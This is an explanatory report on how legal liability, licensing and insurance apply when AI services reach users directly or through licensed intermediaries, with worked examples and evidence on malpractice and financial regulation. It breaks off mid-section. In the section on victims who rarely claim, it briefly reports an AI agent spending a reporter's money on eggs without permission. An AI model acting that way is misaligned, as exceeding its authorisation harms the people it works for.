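# Delivering AI Through Intermediaries That Take On Liability for Outcomes

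## Two routes to the user, and who answers for the result

People can get help from an AI model by two routes, which differ in who has to answer for a mistake. With direct access, a person or business uses the AI company's model directly, by chat or through a programming interface (a connection that lets other software send requests to the model), under the company's terms of use. The other route is through a liability-bearing intermediary, a firm that uses AI to deliver a finished service and is itself answerable to the client, and usually to a regulator, for the result. Both routes may use the same model, because today's leading systems are general-purpose, which *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as able to perform a wide variety of tasks. One model can discuss a drug, draft a court claim and compare pension funds.

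That difference matters most in medicine, law and financial services, because governments have long licensed the people who do this work. The boundary between activities that need a licence and those that do not is called the regulatory perimeter. Inside it, professionals and firms owe clients a standard of care, the level of care the law expects of a competent person or firm doing that work, and falling below it is negligence. Clients also have redress, meaning they can complain and obtain compensation through routes such as courts, ombudsmen (independent officials who settle complaints without a trial) and compensation funds. Professional indemnity insurance, called malpractice insurance in medicine, pays claims against the professional or firm for faulty work. A person who relies on a chatbot may have few of these protections.

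The choice of route has also become a business decision, because some AI companies now sell finished work instead of software. In the Law Gazette in January 2026, Goodman described this trend using two law firms built around AI. Garfield pursues unpaid invoices for its clients, and its co-founder calls the business model "outcomes as a service". Norm Law, which the software company Norm Ai launched, serves large financial institutions, and its lawyers carry final responsibility for the advice. But the chief executive of Harvey, a large supplier of legal AI, denied any plan to open a law firm and argued that equipping all the existing ones is a bigger market.

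### The chain behind one answer

Several organisations usually stand behind an AI system's output. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe a chain with four positions. The developer trains the underlying model. The deployer builds the model into a service and puts it in front of users; a liability-bearing intermediary is one kind of deployer. The user generates the output, for work or privately. The affected person, whom Reed and colleagues call the recipient, lives with the consequences without having had a part in producing them. A patient who asks a chatbot about her own tablets is user and affected person at once. If her doctor consults the chatbot instead, the doctor is the user. (The EU's AI Act, the Union's general law on AI, has other labels: its "provider" is the developer, and its "deployer" is the organisation that uses the system.)

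No one in the chain sees all of it. Developers know how their models tend to fail but not how each customer will use them. Deployers choose the setting, and are often smaller and less technically capable than the developer. Users understand their own work best but may never hear of a weakness that someone found further up the chain. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why warnings are not passed on: companies keep what they know confidential, a company may not realise that it has created a risk, and some risks appear only when one company's component is combined with another's. Suppose a model tends to treat a missing laboratory result as a normal one, and a deployer never connects its service to laboratory records. Either might be tolerable alone, but together they make the product dangerous, and the doctor who uses it sees a recommendation with no sign that a result is missing.

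### One prescription under five arrangements

Even when a prescription renewal looks simple, the patient's laboratory values can call for a change of medication, as Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, pointed out in remarks that Tanner reported in *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (2026). Suppose a patient takes lisinopril, a common drug for high blood pressure, and her latest blood test shows so much potassium that a careful prescriber would stop the drug or cut the dose. Nobody changes the prescription, and she ends up in hospital with a disturbed heart rhythm. The table outlines the legal position, but details vary by country, and courts have settled few of them.

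| Arrangement | Who made the decision | Who owes her a duty of care | Whom she can sue | Whom a regulator can command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She asks a general chatbot | The patient | No professional; the developer's duty is unsettled | The developer, on uncertain grounds | No licence holder; perhaps the developer, under product or consumer law |
| A business builds an app on the model | The patient, on the app's advice | Perhaps the app company | The app company, perhaps the developer | The app company, if the app counts as a medical device |
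| A doctor uses AI as a tool | The doctor | The doctor, and usually the employer | The doctor or employer; the tool's maker for a defect | The doctor, through the licensing board |
| A licensed firm delivers an AI-run service | The AI system, within limits the firm set | The firm | The firm | The firm, and in some fields its managers |
| The AI system holds a form of licence | The AI system | In draft laws, the company behind it | The company behind it | The company behind it |

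A general chatbot cannot write a prescription, but a patient can act on its answer that it is safe to keep taking tablets she already has. *The Fiduciary in the Machine* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm ZwillGen, holds that developers have no inherent fiduciary relationship with end users, meaning one in which the law would oblige them to put users' interests first. The patient might sue over a defective product, but courts have mostly treated software as information rather than a product. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, told reporters that it had authorised no AI chatbots, according to PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back*. The FDA therefore has no authorisation to withdraw.

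An app puts a company between the patient and the developer. That company wrote the instructions, chose the data and marketed the app for blood pressure, so it is the natural first defendant. But it may be judgment-proof, meaning it has too few assets and too little insurance to pay for the harm it causes. Nor is a business in this position automatically a liability-bearing intermediary, since it may have no licence and may sell its advice under terms that disclaim medical care.

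Existing law copes best with doctors who use AI as a tool, because it assumes that a human professional decides. According to an American Medical Association (AMA) brief, a Texas statute lets practitioners use AI in diagnosis if they stay within the scope of their licence, tell the patient and review the records that the AI created. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* explains that in Britain and the EU, a doctor who uses an unapproved device may also give the patient strong evidence of negligence. Relying on a human professional works less well when that person has too many cases to pay attention to each one. ZwillGen gives the example of an adviser who nominally supervises 10,000 AI-managed clients and can exercise almost no judgment over any of them. A doctor who signs renewals at that pace is still liable, but without the control that justified the liability.

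When a licensed firm delivers the service, the system can approve each renewal without anyone claiming that a human weighed it. The firm answers for the system's errors much as it would for mistakes by its staff. Blaming the machine has not worked well as a defence. The Dutch tax authority tried this after an automated scoring system had marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected fraudsters. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected the argument, Reed and colleagues report, because an organisation that uses a system's output takes on responsibility for it. British financial regulation also holds senior managers personally responsible. Enforcement is milder than these rules suggest, because a regulator will struggle to justify a heavy penalty for an isolated failure if the firm had sound controls. Services that run with no human sign-off are still rare in this field.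 In Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals, a licensed practitioner was still authorising every request in November 2026, according to Tanner.

Licensing the AI system itself is the most radical of the five ideas, at least in name. ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025) describes a bill in the US Congress that would let AI qualify as a practitioner able to prescribe drugs, provided that the state authorises it and the FDA approves it. But software owns nothing and cannot be a defendant, so a person or company has to be liable for what it does. Iowa General Assembly's *House Study Bill 766*, introduced in 2026, addressed this by licensing the company that operates the service. The company would have needed liability insurance equivalent to a human specialist's and a bond of at least $50,000 for claims the insurance did not cover. A patient's reasonable reliance on the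 service would have created a provider–patient relationship, with the usual civil liability.

Under Iowa's bill, the licensed AI would have been a liability-bearing intermediary without a responsible clinician. The bill required the company to name a physician as medical director, but that physician would carry no professional liability for the AI's outputs. The bill also limited damages for pain and other non-financial harm while the licence was provisional, except in cases of gross negligence or worse. It followed the Cicero Institute's *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026), a template from a policy group that wants to stop states from using medical regulation to protect the incomes of human practitioners. Versions failed in Iowa and Idaho, and the institute posted a revised text in September, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026),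 a physician's commentary. The AMA uses "licensure" more narrowly, to mean permission to run an AI system in a defined clinical capacity, and expressly not a licence to practise medicine.

### What a regulator can order

After the patient reaches hospital, much depends on the powers that legislation gives the regulator. Under the Iowa General Assembly bill, for example, companies would have reported adverse events and performance figures to a board every year. The board could have demanded changes, such as confining a service to certain conditions, capping patient numbers or requiring a physician to check a set number of cases. It could also have suspended a licence if safety outcomes got worse, and imposed penalties of up to $1,000 per violation per day. Its sanctions did not include compensation, so the patient would still have had to claim against the company or go to court.

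The board's authority would also have covered only the service, because the bill exempted companies that develop or own a model without marketing it for patient care. If the fault lay in the model's training, the board could have shut the service down but could not have ordered the developer to repair the model. Some direct access would also have been outside the board's authority, because an AI that only advises on a chronic, non-critical condition would not have needed a licence. Stable high blood pressure would probably have counted as such a condition.

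Other regimes divide responsibility differently. Under the EU's AI Act, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must itself suspend use when it has reason to think the system may pose a risk. In British finance, Reed and colleagues expected major AI providers to be designated "critical third parties" by the end of 2026, which would bring developers partly under financial supervision. In the United States, it is unclear which regulator oversees an AI prescriber. States license the practice of medicine and the FDA regulates devices, and Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, calls the legal picture unsettled at minimum. Many states considered bills on liability for harm from AI tools in 2026, but none had passed when Manatt Health published its *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026).

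### Four tests of a good match

Whether an arrangement matches accountability to risk comes down to four questions about the party that bears responsibility.

1. Can it reduce the risk?
2. Can it pay for the harm?
3. Can a regulator command it?
4. Can the injured person find it and claim against it?

Reducing a risk takes both knowledge and control. Nonalgorithmic reports that the AMA's liability brief of October 2026 adopts a similar principle, assigning accountability by each party's authority, access to information and ability to prevent harm. But this test seldom identifies a single party. In the lisinopril case, the developer could train the model to ask for missing results, the deployer could connect the laboratory records, and a doctor could look at the chart. Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated user of the AI primarily responsible and give others duties in proportion to what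 they contribute, know and control.

Ability to pay depends on assets and insurance, and on contracts that the patient never sees. These contracts can include an indemnity, which is one party's promise to cover another's losses, or a liability cap, which limits how much one party has to pay the other. If a clinic owes a patient a large sum and its software supplier has capped its own liability at a year's fees, the clinic or its insurer bears the rest, even if the supplier caused the error.

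A regulator's power to give a firm orders usually comes with a licence, but a firm can also accept it by agreement, as when it enters a regulatory sandbox. This is a scheme that relaxes specified rules for a limited time so that the firm can try out a service under supervision. The last test, which is easy to overlook, is whether the injured person can find someone to claim against. She has to know that an AI system was involved and which company ran it, and a chain of suppliers can hide both. A named, licensed firm has a clear advantage on this test.

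A party can meet some of the four tests and fail others. An intermediary may be insured, licensed and easy to find, yet unable to alter the model. The developer can alter it, and may be the richest party in the chain, but may owe the patient no clear duty. The tests also don't measure loyalty. ZwillGen separates the duty of care, which concerns whether the work was good, from the duty of loyalty, which concerns whose interests it served. A service can be accurate and still steer patients to its owner's pharmacy. Finally, the tests describe where responsibility falls, not whether moving it prevents errors. That is an empirical question, and almost no study has changed who is liable while keeping the AI the same.

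### Vetted access

Vetted access, in which a developer gives a strong model only to customers it has checked, is easy to confuse with delivery through an intermediary that takes on liability. Anthropic's releases of 9 November 2026 are a current example of vetted access. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. The split dates from June 2026, when Anthropic launched Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

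Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the rules for security work. Applicants prove their identity, describe their work and attest to security controls such as multi-factor login. Approval covers work on an organisation's own systems, and organisations that want to serve customers must apply separately. One arrangement that Anthropic will approve is much like an intermediary. The firm's staff use the model, review the results and hand over finished work, the customer never prompts the model, and a named company officer signs off.

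The two arrangements differ, however, in whom the firm answers to. Anthropic sets the conditions of access and can narrow or withdraw it at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Its listed application requirements include neither liability insurance nor a commitment to compensate outsiders. A security firm that crashes a hospital's records system during a test may well be liable to the hospital, but that liability comes from its contract and the ordinary law of negligence, and would exist without the vetting. Vetting addresses the risk of misuse, as intended, but gives an injured third party no new defendant or source of payment.

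## What the economics of liability predicts

In the standard economic view, whoever could have prevented an accident most cheaply should pay for it. The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed this idea in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He argued that accident law should minimize the sum of the costs of accidents and the costs of avoiding them. The loss should therefore fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can reduce this total at least expense, regardless of who is to blame. A party that has to pay for accidents will prevent the ones that cost less to prevent than to suffer.

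An AI service complicates this answer because, as in the lisinopril case, the developer and the intermediary can often prevent the same error.

### The basic model and an example

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, set out a model with a single injurer, who should choose the level of care that minimises the cost of care plus the probability of an accident times the size of the loss. An AI service needs one more variable. Let *d* be what the developer spends on care per case, *i* what the intermediary spends, *p(d, i)* the probability of harm and *H* its size. The best result for everyone taken together is the pair of *d* and *i* that minimises

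*d + i + p(d, i) × H*

Each party should keep spending until the last pound of care reduces expected harm, meaning probability times size, by exactly one pound.

Suppose an error would cause £500,000 of harm and, without precautions, has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring. Expected harm is then £500 a case. Review by a professional at the intermediary costs £100 a case and cuts the chance to 1 in 2,000, which saves £250. Adding testing by the developer costs £40 a case and cuts the chance to 1 in 4,000, which saves another £125. Each precaution therefore saves more than it costs. If testing would also halve the risk in cases that nobody reviews, the combined cost of precautions and expected harm is £500 a case with neither precaution, £350 with review alone, £290 with testing alone and £265 with both.

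| Precautions | Cost of care | Expected harm | Total per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £0 | £500 | £500 |
| Review only | £100 | £250 | £350 |
| Testing only | £40 | £250 | £290 |
| Both | £140 | £125 | £265 |

On these figures the developer is the cheapest cost avoider, because testing reduces harm as much as review does for less than half the price. If customers had direct access and the developer paid in full for harm, the developer would test the model and no one would review its output, at a total cost of £290 a case. That is less than the total cost when an intermediary carefully reviews the output of an untested model. The intermediary route costs less than direct access only if it leads to both testing and review. It then saves £25 a case, which extra legal and administrative costs could easily use up.

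The figures are invented, so they illustrate how the incentives work but not how large they are. If review caught nine errors in ten instead of half, review alone would bring the total down to £150, and the intermediary would be the cheapest cost avoider by a wide margin. Which party is the cheapest cost avoider therefore depends heavily on how well professionals catch a model's mistakes.

### When the liable party cannot pay

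Liability motivates a firm only up to the amount it can lose. In Shavell's illustration, an injurer with $30,000 treats a $100,000 judgment like a $30,000 one. Suppose the intermediary must pay for every harm its service causes but has only £100,000. Review costs £100 a case but saves only £50, by cutting the expected payment from £100 to £50, so the intermediary skips it. It would need assets of £200,000 for review to pay for itself.

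A contract that caps a rich developer's liability can weaken its incentive to test, just as a lack of money does for a small firm. If the cap is £20,000, testing a model whose output the intermediary reviews saves the developer £5 a case but costs £40, so the developer does not test.

Better models weaken the intermediary's incentive to review cases. Once the developer has tested the model, review prevents one harm in every 4,000 cases instead of one in every 2,000, so the intermediary will review only if a harm would cost it at least £400,000. Size also matters, because a firm that handles 10,000 unreviewed cases should expect ten harms, or £5 million in claims, and a single fault in the model could cause several of them at once.

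A firm that cannot pay for all the harm it might cause also takes on too much work. Shavell gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. In the AI example, the firm with £100,000 expects to pay out £100 per unreviewed case, so it will accept any case that earns more than £100, even though each one causes £500 of expected harm.

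The problem is smaller under a negligence rule than under strict liability, where a firm must pay however careful it was and review only lowers the odds of having to pay. If the law sets review as the standard of care for negligence, a firm that reviews owes nothing. It therefore weighs the £100 cost of review against the whole payment it would expect to make without review, and it will review if it has more than £100,000, half the amount needed under strict liability. Professionals are mostly held to a negligence standard, so this strengthens the case for delivering AI through intermediaries, provided that courts can tell whether a professional reviewed the work or only signed it.

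However, few victims claim, which weakens both rules. Arlen and MacLeod (2003), in *Malpractice Liability for Physicians and Managed Care Organizations*, point out that most victims of medical negligence never sue, and illustrate the effect with a one-in-eight chance that a negligent physician has to pay. At those odds, a £100 review saves even a firm with ample funds only about £31 a case under strict liability, or £63 under negligence. To restore the incentive, a court would have to award eight times the harm, or £4 million, which would make many more defendants judgment-proof. The problem is most extreme for small losses. Hardly anyone would go to court over the $31.43 of a reporter's money that OpenAI's agent Operator spent on eggs without permission, a case described by Haykel (2025) in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*.

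The firms that most need insurance have the least reason to buy it. Full cover priced at the expected payout would cost the firm with £100,000 at least £250 a case, whereas the firm expects to lose £100 a case if it is uninsured and careless. Most of the premium would pay for losses that the firm would otherwise leave its victims to bear.

Compulsory insurance solves this only if the insurer can see how careful the firm is. An insurer that can verify review will charge £250 for a reviewed case and £500 for an unreviewed one, so the firm spends £100 on review to save £250 on the premium. If the insurer cannot verify review, it charges the same premium either way and the firm skips review. The firm may become less careful than it was without insurance, because its own assets are no longer at risk. Shavell expects insurers to do well at checking safety devices and badly at checking behaviour,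 such as how well a company trains its operators. An AI service involves both, since an insurer can use a log to confirm that a clinician opened a file but not that she thought about it.

Financial requirements may also keep out parties with few assets whose activity would have been worthwhile, as Shavell (2005) observes in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*. A start-up might be able to pay for the harm it will cause on average but unable to show that it could pay for the worst case.

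### Organisations that direct the work

If the person doing the work cannot pay damages, the law can hold the organisation behind that person liable. Arlen and MacLeod studied this kind of liability for American managed care organisations, health insurers that review a doctor's proposed treatment and can refuse to cover it. These insurers influenced treatment but were generally not liable for doctors' mistakes, because the doctors were independent contractors.

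Their companion paper, *Torts, Expertise, and Authority*, contains the formal model. Let *a* be the probability that the organisation overrules the doctor, and *e* the probability that the doctor knows enough to choose correctly. If the organisation's choice brings the patient an average benefit of *O*, the right treatment *G* and a mistaken one *M*, the patient can expect

*a × O + (1 − a) × [e × G + (1 − e) × M]*

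The doctor can raise *e* by studying, but no contract can specify how much study is enough, and doctors seldom know when they are making a mistake. More expertise is worth *(1 − a) × (G − M)* to the patient, so it loses value as the organisation overrules the doctor more often. Without liability, the organisation may overrule doctors too often, and doctors may study too little.

The same structure fits an AI service if the developer takes the doctor's place. The developer's investment in the model raises *e* long before any particular client appears, and the intermediary's rules and overrides determine *a*. Both parties affect the result in ways that a client cannot observe or bargain over.

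When doctors can pay damages and make enforceable contracts with the organisation, it makes no difference which of them the patient sues. A liable doctor asks for higher pay to cover expected claims, and a liable organisation recovers its losses from the doctor. Arlen and MacLeod call this the neutrality result, which earlier economists had proved for simpler cases. The result fails, and holding the organisation liable works better, when doctors cannot pay the damages or when their insurance premiums do not reflect their own records.

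They argue that liability should not depend on how closely the organisation controls its doctors, because the organisation could then escape liability by giving up controls that prevent mistakes. Similarly, a firm that is liable for an AI model's output only when it supervises the model can save money by not supervising it. They also find that a ban on liability waivers can leave even well-informed patients better off, because care depends on what the provider does after the patient has signed. Direct access to AI often comes with terms of use that disclaim responsibility, which raise the same problem.

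But the case for moving liability to the organisation assumes that the organisation is richer than the people it directs. *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (Kraakman, 1998), a survey of this literature, cites Shavell's warning that this cannot be presumed outside large firms and their employees. In AI services, the developer may well be richer than the intermediary, as when a small law firm or clinic buys from one of the world's richest companies. The argument from ability to pay then favours holding the developer liable as well.

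Liability can also discourage a firm from looking for mistakes. A firm that audits its AI system will prevent some errors, but the audit also produces evidence that people harmed by the remaining errors can use against it. Kraakman reports two remedies from the literature, a separate duty to monitor, with penalties for neglecting it, and legal protection for the results of internal audits. Holding a party liable when it cannot monitor at all may even reduce safety, because the party that can monitor then has less reason to prevent harm.

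### The intermediary as gatekeeper

Towards its client, an intermediary is the provider. Towards the developer it is closer to what Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, had in mind: a private party that can disrupt misconduct by withholding cooperation. The classic examples are accountants and lawyers, whom the law may penalise for a client's fraud that they could have stopped. An intermediary has the same kind of power if it can refuse to deploy a model that has not passed adequate tests. (An untested model is not misconduct in itself, so the comparison concerns the power to refuse.)

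Screening by intermediaries is useful only if people can't easily bypass it. If a hundred clinics reject a model for giving unsafe drug advice, the developer loses those customers, but patients can still ask its public chatbot the same questions. Because clinics and the chatbot compete for patients, strict liability for licensed clinics could even push patients towards the chatbot, if the cost of review makes clinics too expensive.

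Gatekeeper liability is also hard to justify over simpler rules. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017), an article on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, says that gatekeeper and direct liability together must deter wrongdoing at lower cost than the alternatives would, and that the conditions for this are difficult to establish. Most of the theory also assumed a single gatekeeper, although lawyers, bankers and accountants often work on the same transaction, as *Multiple Gatekeepers* points out. In the worked example, review is worth £250 a case if nobody tests the model and £125 if the developer does, so how much care one party should take depends on what the other is doing.

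### When one liable intermediary is enough

Suppose the law makes only the intermediary liable, for the full £500,000, and every victim claims. The intermediary reviews each case, because a review costs £100 and saves it at least £125. It also wants a tested model, which saves it another £125 a case, so it will pay the developer any price between £40 and £125 for the testing. Both firms therefore take precautions, although the client can sue only one of them. This works only if the intermediary can pay for the harm, observe and influence the model's quality, and pass losses upstream.

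An intermediary's incentive to take precautions depends on how much it can pay in damages. With £50,000, it saves at most £25 a case from either testing or review, so it buys neither. With £100,000, it would pay for testing, which saves it £50 a case when nobody reviews, but it would still skip review.

**Observing and influencing the model.** An intermediary that cannot tell whether the developer has tested the model cannot make payment depend on testing. It could instead ask the developer to bear a fixed share of every loss, but no share gives both parties enough reason to take care. The developer will spend £40 on testing only if it stands to lose at least £160,000 per harm, and the intermediary will spend £100 on review only if it stands to lose at least £400,000. These amounts add up to £560,000, which is more than the whole loss.

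A contract based on fault does better. The developer repays the full £500,000 only if it skipped the agreed tests. Skipping them would then cost it £250 a case, so it runs them. The intermediary bears every loss from a tested model, so it still reviews. To enforce the contract, however, the intermediary has to find out whether the developer ran the tests. *The New Gatekeepers* describes rules in other industries that require firms to reserve a contractual right to inspect third parties and to punish violations. It also warns that such rules, if poorly designed, give private firms power without accountability.

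A separate difficulty is that many intermediaries use the same model, so each has limited influence over whether it is tested. Suppose testing costs a single £4 million, or £40 per case over 100,000 cases. An intermediary with 10,000 of those cases would gain £1.25 million from testing, so it would not pay for it alone. All the intermediaries together would gain £12.5 million, but each would prefer the others to pay. A liable developer would not face this problem, because it would count the savings across all its customers.

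**Passing losses upstream.** A developer has little financial reason to keep a promise to test if breaking it costs less than testing. With liability capped at £20,000, a developer that skips the tests saves £40 a case and loses only £10, even under the fault-based contract. The intermediary could get round the cap by inspecting test results before it pays, but it may discover a gap in the testing only after someone has been hurt. Its other option is to stop buying from the developer.

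### How liability can reduce access

In the model in *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (Luan, Singh and Dai, 2026), the only pressure on the developer is lost sales. A 2024 US rule, which is the background to the model, bars healthcare providers that receive federal funds from discriminating through clinical algorithms. It applies to developers only if they are such providers themselves. In the model, the developer first decides how accurate its AI will be for each of two groups of patients. Accuracy costs more for the disadvantaged group, for instance because the developer has less data on it. A physician then decides for each patient whether to consult the AI. She faces liability if the AI is less accurate for disadvantaged patients and she follows a wrong recommendation for one of them.

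She consults the AI when she is unsure which of two treatments is right. For disadvantaged patients, the share of cases in which she does so is

*[(2ρ − 1)b − 2(1 − ρ)L − 2k] / b*

where *ρ* is the AI's accuracy for that group, *b* the benefit of the right treatment, *L* the weight she gives to liability for an error, and *k* the net cost of consulting the AI. Take *b* as 100, *k* as 10 and accuracy as 80%. Without liability she consults the AI in 40% of these cases. If *L* is 50, the share falls to 20%, while nothing changes for other patients. A rule meant to protect disadvantaged patients has halved their access to a tool that would still have helped many of them.

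The company earns a fee for each use, so it has a reason to improve accuracy for the disadvantaged group. If it raises that accuracy to 90%, the share recovers to 50%. Luan and colleagues show that, as liability rises from a low level, use for disadvantaged patients can first fall and then rise again. Once liability passes a threshold, the company switches to a design that is equally accurate for both groups, which removes this liability. Whether use falls before it rises depends on the fee. With a low fee, use falls for as long as the company keeps the unequal design, and with a high fee it rises throughout.

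Requiring equal accuracy outright instead can also do harm. The company meets the requirement mostly by lowering accuracy for the advantaged group, and under some conditions both groups end up worse off. One reason is that payment for each use encourages physicians to consult the AI when it adds little.

These results are deduced from assumptions rather than observed in physicians. The model leaves out ordinary malpractice liability and assumes that the physician knows how accurate the AI is for each group. It also treats any gap in accuracy between groups as a source of liability, which the actual rule may not do. Still, the mechanism is general. Holding the user liable leads the developer to improve the AI only if lost sales would cost the developer more than the improvement.

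### The objection that liability suppresses useful services

Since the US rule was proposed in 2022, commentators have warned that it would lead providers to abandon algorithms and that patients would suffer. The economic reasoning is that an intermediary pays for the harm its service causes but collects only part of the benefit. Suppose a service is worth £240 to the client and another £400 to other people, such as relatives who no longer have to provide care. With both precautions and full strict liability, it costs £265 a case. The client will not pay that much, so nobody offers the service, even though it would have left society £375 better off.

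Immunity from liability would bring the service back, but without the precautions. Expected harm would return to £500, and clients unaware of the risk would still buy the service. With total benefits of £640, society would be £140 better off, so on these numbers immunity is better than strict liability. If the benefit to other people were only £200, immunity would leave society £60 worse off.

Supporters of liability can reply that the missing £25 is a payment problem. A public subsidy or an increase in insurance reimbursement of that amount would make the service viable with both precautions in place. But paying for each use can encourage overuse, as it does in Luan and colleagues' model.

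Another reply is that professionals seldom face strict liability. Under a negligence rule, a firm that ensures both precautions are taken owes nothing for the remaining harm. Its cost is £140 a case, well below the £240 the client will pay, although the remaining £125 of expected harm then falls on clients. This reply is weaker if careful firms can still fall below the standard by accident. Arlen and MacLeod find that excessive damages then distort behaviour, because even a careful provider cannot be sure of escaping liability. The multiplied awards that make up for missing claims would therefore have to be set fairly precisely.

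Haykel describes two ways of relying less on lawsuits. Companies could receive immunity in exchange for outside audits and disclosure, or a no-fault scheme could compensate victims without proof of negligence. Audits are only as good as the auditors' knowledge of what makes a model safe, and a company that passes them no longer pays for any harm it still causes. A no-fault scheme would help the many victims who never sue. But if it charges every firm the same levy per case, a firm that spends £100 on checking pays the same levy as one that spends nothing, as happens with premiums when an insurer cannot observe checking.

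## Whether carrying liability improved earlier services

If liability improves services, doctors who face more lawsuits should injure fewer patients, and a firm that must answer for another firm's conduct should supervise it closely. Both predictions can be checked against records from before AI. American states have changed their malpractice laws many times, the US military bars some of its patients from suing, and Britain has let licensed financial firms vouch for unlicensed ones since 1986. The collapse of a US financial technology company in 2024 adds a case in which nobody in the chain of companies could say who owned what.

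### Malpractice liability and the quality of care

In *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*, Mello, Frakes and colleagues (2020) reviewed 37 studies published between 1990 and 2019. The studies compared a measure of liability risk, such as doctors' insurance premiums, the frequency of paid claims or a change in state law, with a measure of how patients fared. Most found no association between the two.

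| Outcome | Studies | No association | Some or limited evidence of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstetric outcomes, such as birth injuries | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Deaths outside obstetrics | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Readmissions and avoidable admissions | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures, such as safety indicators and patient satisfaction | 12 | 7 | 5 |

The study designs varied too much for Mello and colleagues to combine the results into a single estimate. A count of studies is less informative because it weights weak and strong studies equally and doesn't show how large an effect the studies could have missed.

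In *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care*, an editorial published alongside the review, Sage and Underhill (2020) accept the review's conclusion but explain why a real effect might be hard to see. They point out that 21 of the 37 studies measured liability at least partly by claims or insurance costs, which rise when doctors are careless. Careless doctors would then show both high liability and poor results, even if fear of claims made every doctor somewhat more careful, and the two effects could cancel out. Studies of changes in the law mostly avoid this problem but have another, because doctors often do not know their state's law or that it has changed.

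For liability to improve care, doctors also have to believe that good care protects them from lawsuits. Lawsuits are an unreliable sign of bad care, since some patients sue without good grounds and many who have good grounds don't sue. Sage and Underhill add that doctors judge their legal risk more by rumour and anecdote than by evidence.

The standard of care the law sets for doctors may affect the quality of treatment more than the damages they risk paying. In *Does medical malpractice law improve health care quality*, Frakes and Jena (2016) used hospital discharge records to study states that had changed their malpractice rules. They found signs that treatment improved where reforms held doctors to a higher clinical standard, but no sign that it got worse after states capped damages for non-financial harm. If the same holds for AI services, a court ruling that a competent firm must check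 laboratory results before renewing a prescription could improve safety more than a larger award against a firm that failed to check.

### Patients who cannot sue

Most malpractice studies compare more liability with less, but the US military health system allows a comparison between some liability and none. Active-duty personnel treated by military doctors on a base cannot sue the doctors or the government. Family members treated there can sue, and so can anyone whom the military health system sends to a civilian hospital.

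Frakes and Gruber, in *Defensive Medicine*, used this patchwork to estimate how immunity affects treatment. Military and civilian hospitals differ in many ways besides liability, so they compared the gap between the two settings for active-duty patients with the gap for family members, who could sue in both. As an invented example, suppose hospitals on base provide 3% less care than civilian ones to family members and 8% less to active-duty patients. The 3% reflects other differences between the hospitals, and the remaining 5 percentage points are the estimated effect of immunity.

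*Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that patients who could not sue received about 5% less inpatient care and 22% less diagnostic testing. The researchers found no evidence that these patients had more deaths or readmissions, but did not consider the question settled.

Frakes and Gruber also tested the result using hospital closures. The military closed 15 base hospitals during the study period, 2003 to 2013, which moved some active-duty patients to civilian hospitals, where they had the right to sue. After a closure, treatment intensity for active-duty patients in the area rose by roughly 3% to 4% relative to other patients. The result also held for conditions whose treatment patients cannot easily postpone, which makes it less likely that the result came from people with different needs choosing different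 hospitals.

Liability led doctors in the military health system to order more tests, without any visible gain in health. A liable AI service might similarly add reviews and referrals that protect it in court but do little for the client. Two features of the military system limit the comparison, according to the NBER summary. Its doctors are more likely than others to be on a salary, so they may have less to gain from an extra test, and active-duty patients are unusually healthy. Fewer than one in 200 patients in the sample died within 90 days of admission. Among frailer people, missing a test could do more harm.

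Immunity also leaves injured people without compensation, whatever it does to the quality of care. The Pacific Legal Foundation, an advocacy group that opposes the immunity, reports in *The Feres Doctrine* that the military branches received 597 malpractice claims from 2020 to 2024 and approved 20. Some of the rejected claims may have been weak, but a process that approves about 3% of claims is a poor substitute for access to a court. A liability rule that prevented no injuries could still be worth having because it compensates injured people and because lawsuits uncover facts.

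The medical evidence applies only partly to AI. Much of it concerns individual doctors who buy their own insurance. Sage and Underhill regard that arrangement as obsolete, because most American doctors now work for hospitals or large groups and serious errors tend to have organisational causes. They expect liability to do more good when it falls on the organisation, an approach Mello and colleagues also favour. An AI intermediary is already an organisation, and when it finds a fault it can change the software for every client at once. There is therefore reason to expect a stronger response to liability than individual doctors have shown, but no study in the review measured it.

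### One firm answering for another

Britain's appointed representatives regime is closer to the AI case, because it makes a licensed firm responsible for someone else's work. An appointed representative is a person or business that carries out a regulated financial activity, usually giving advice or arranging sales, without its own licence. A licensed firm, called the principal, accepts responsibility for that activity in a written agreement. The law treats anything the representative does within the scope of that agreement as the principal's own act.

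Parliament created the regime mainly so that self-employed salespeople could sell insurers' products. Vets, dentists, car makers and airlines now also use it to offer insurance or credit alongside their main business. Some principals, known as regulatory hosts, do little regulated business themselves and mostly oversee others who use their licence.

The results worried the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises the conduct of British financial firms. Its paper *Improving the Appointed Representatives regime* (2021) reported that principals generated 50% to 400% more complaints and supervisory cases than other licensed firms. Principals and their representatives also accounted for roughly £670 million of the £1.1 billion in claims (61%) on the Financial Services Compensation Scheme from 2018 to mid-2019. The industry-funded scheme pays customers when a failed firm cannot, so these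 claims were for money that legally responsible firms owed but could not pay.

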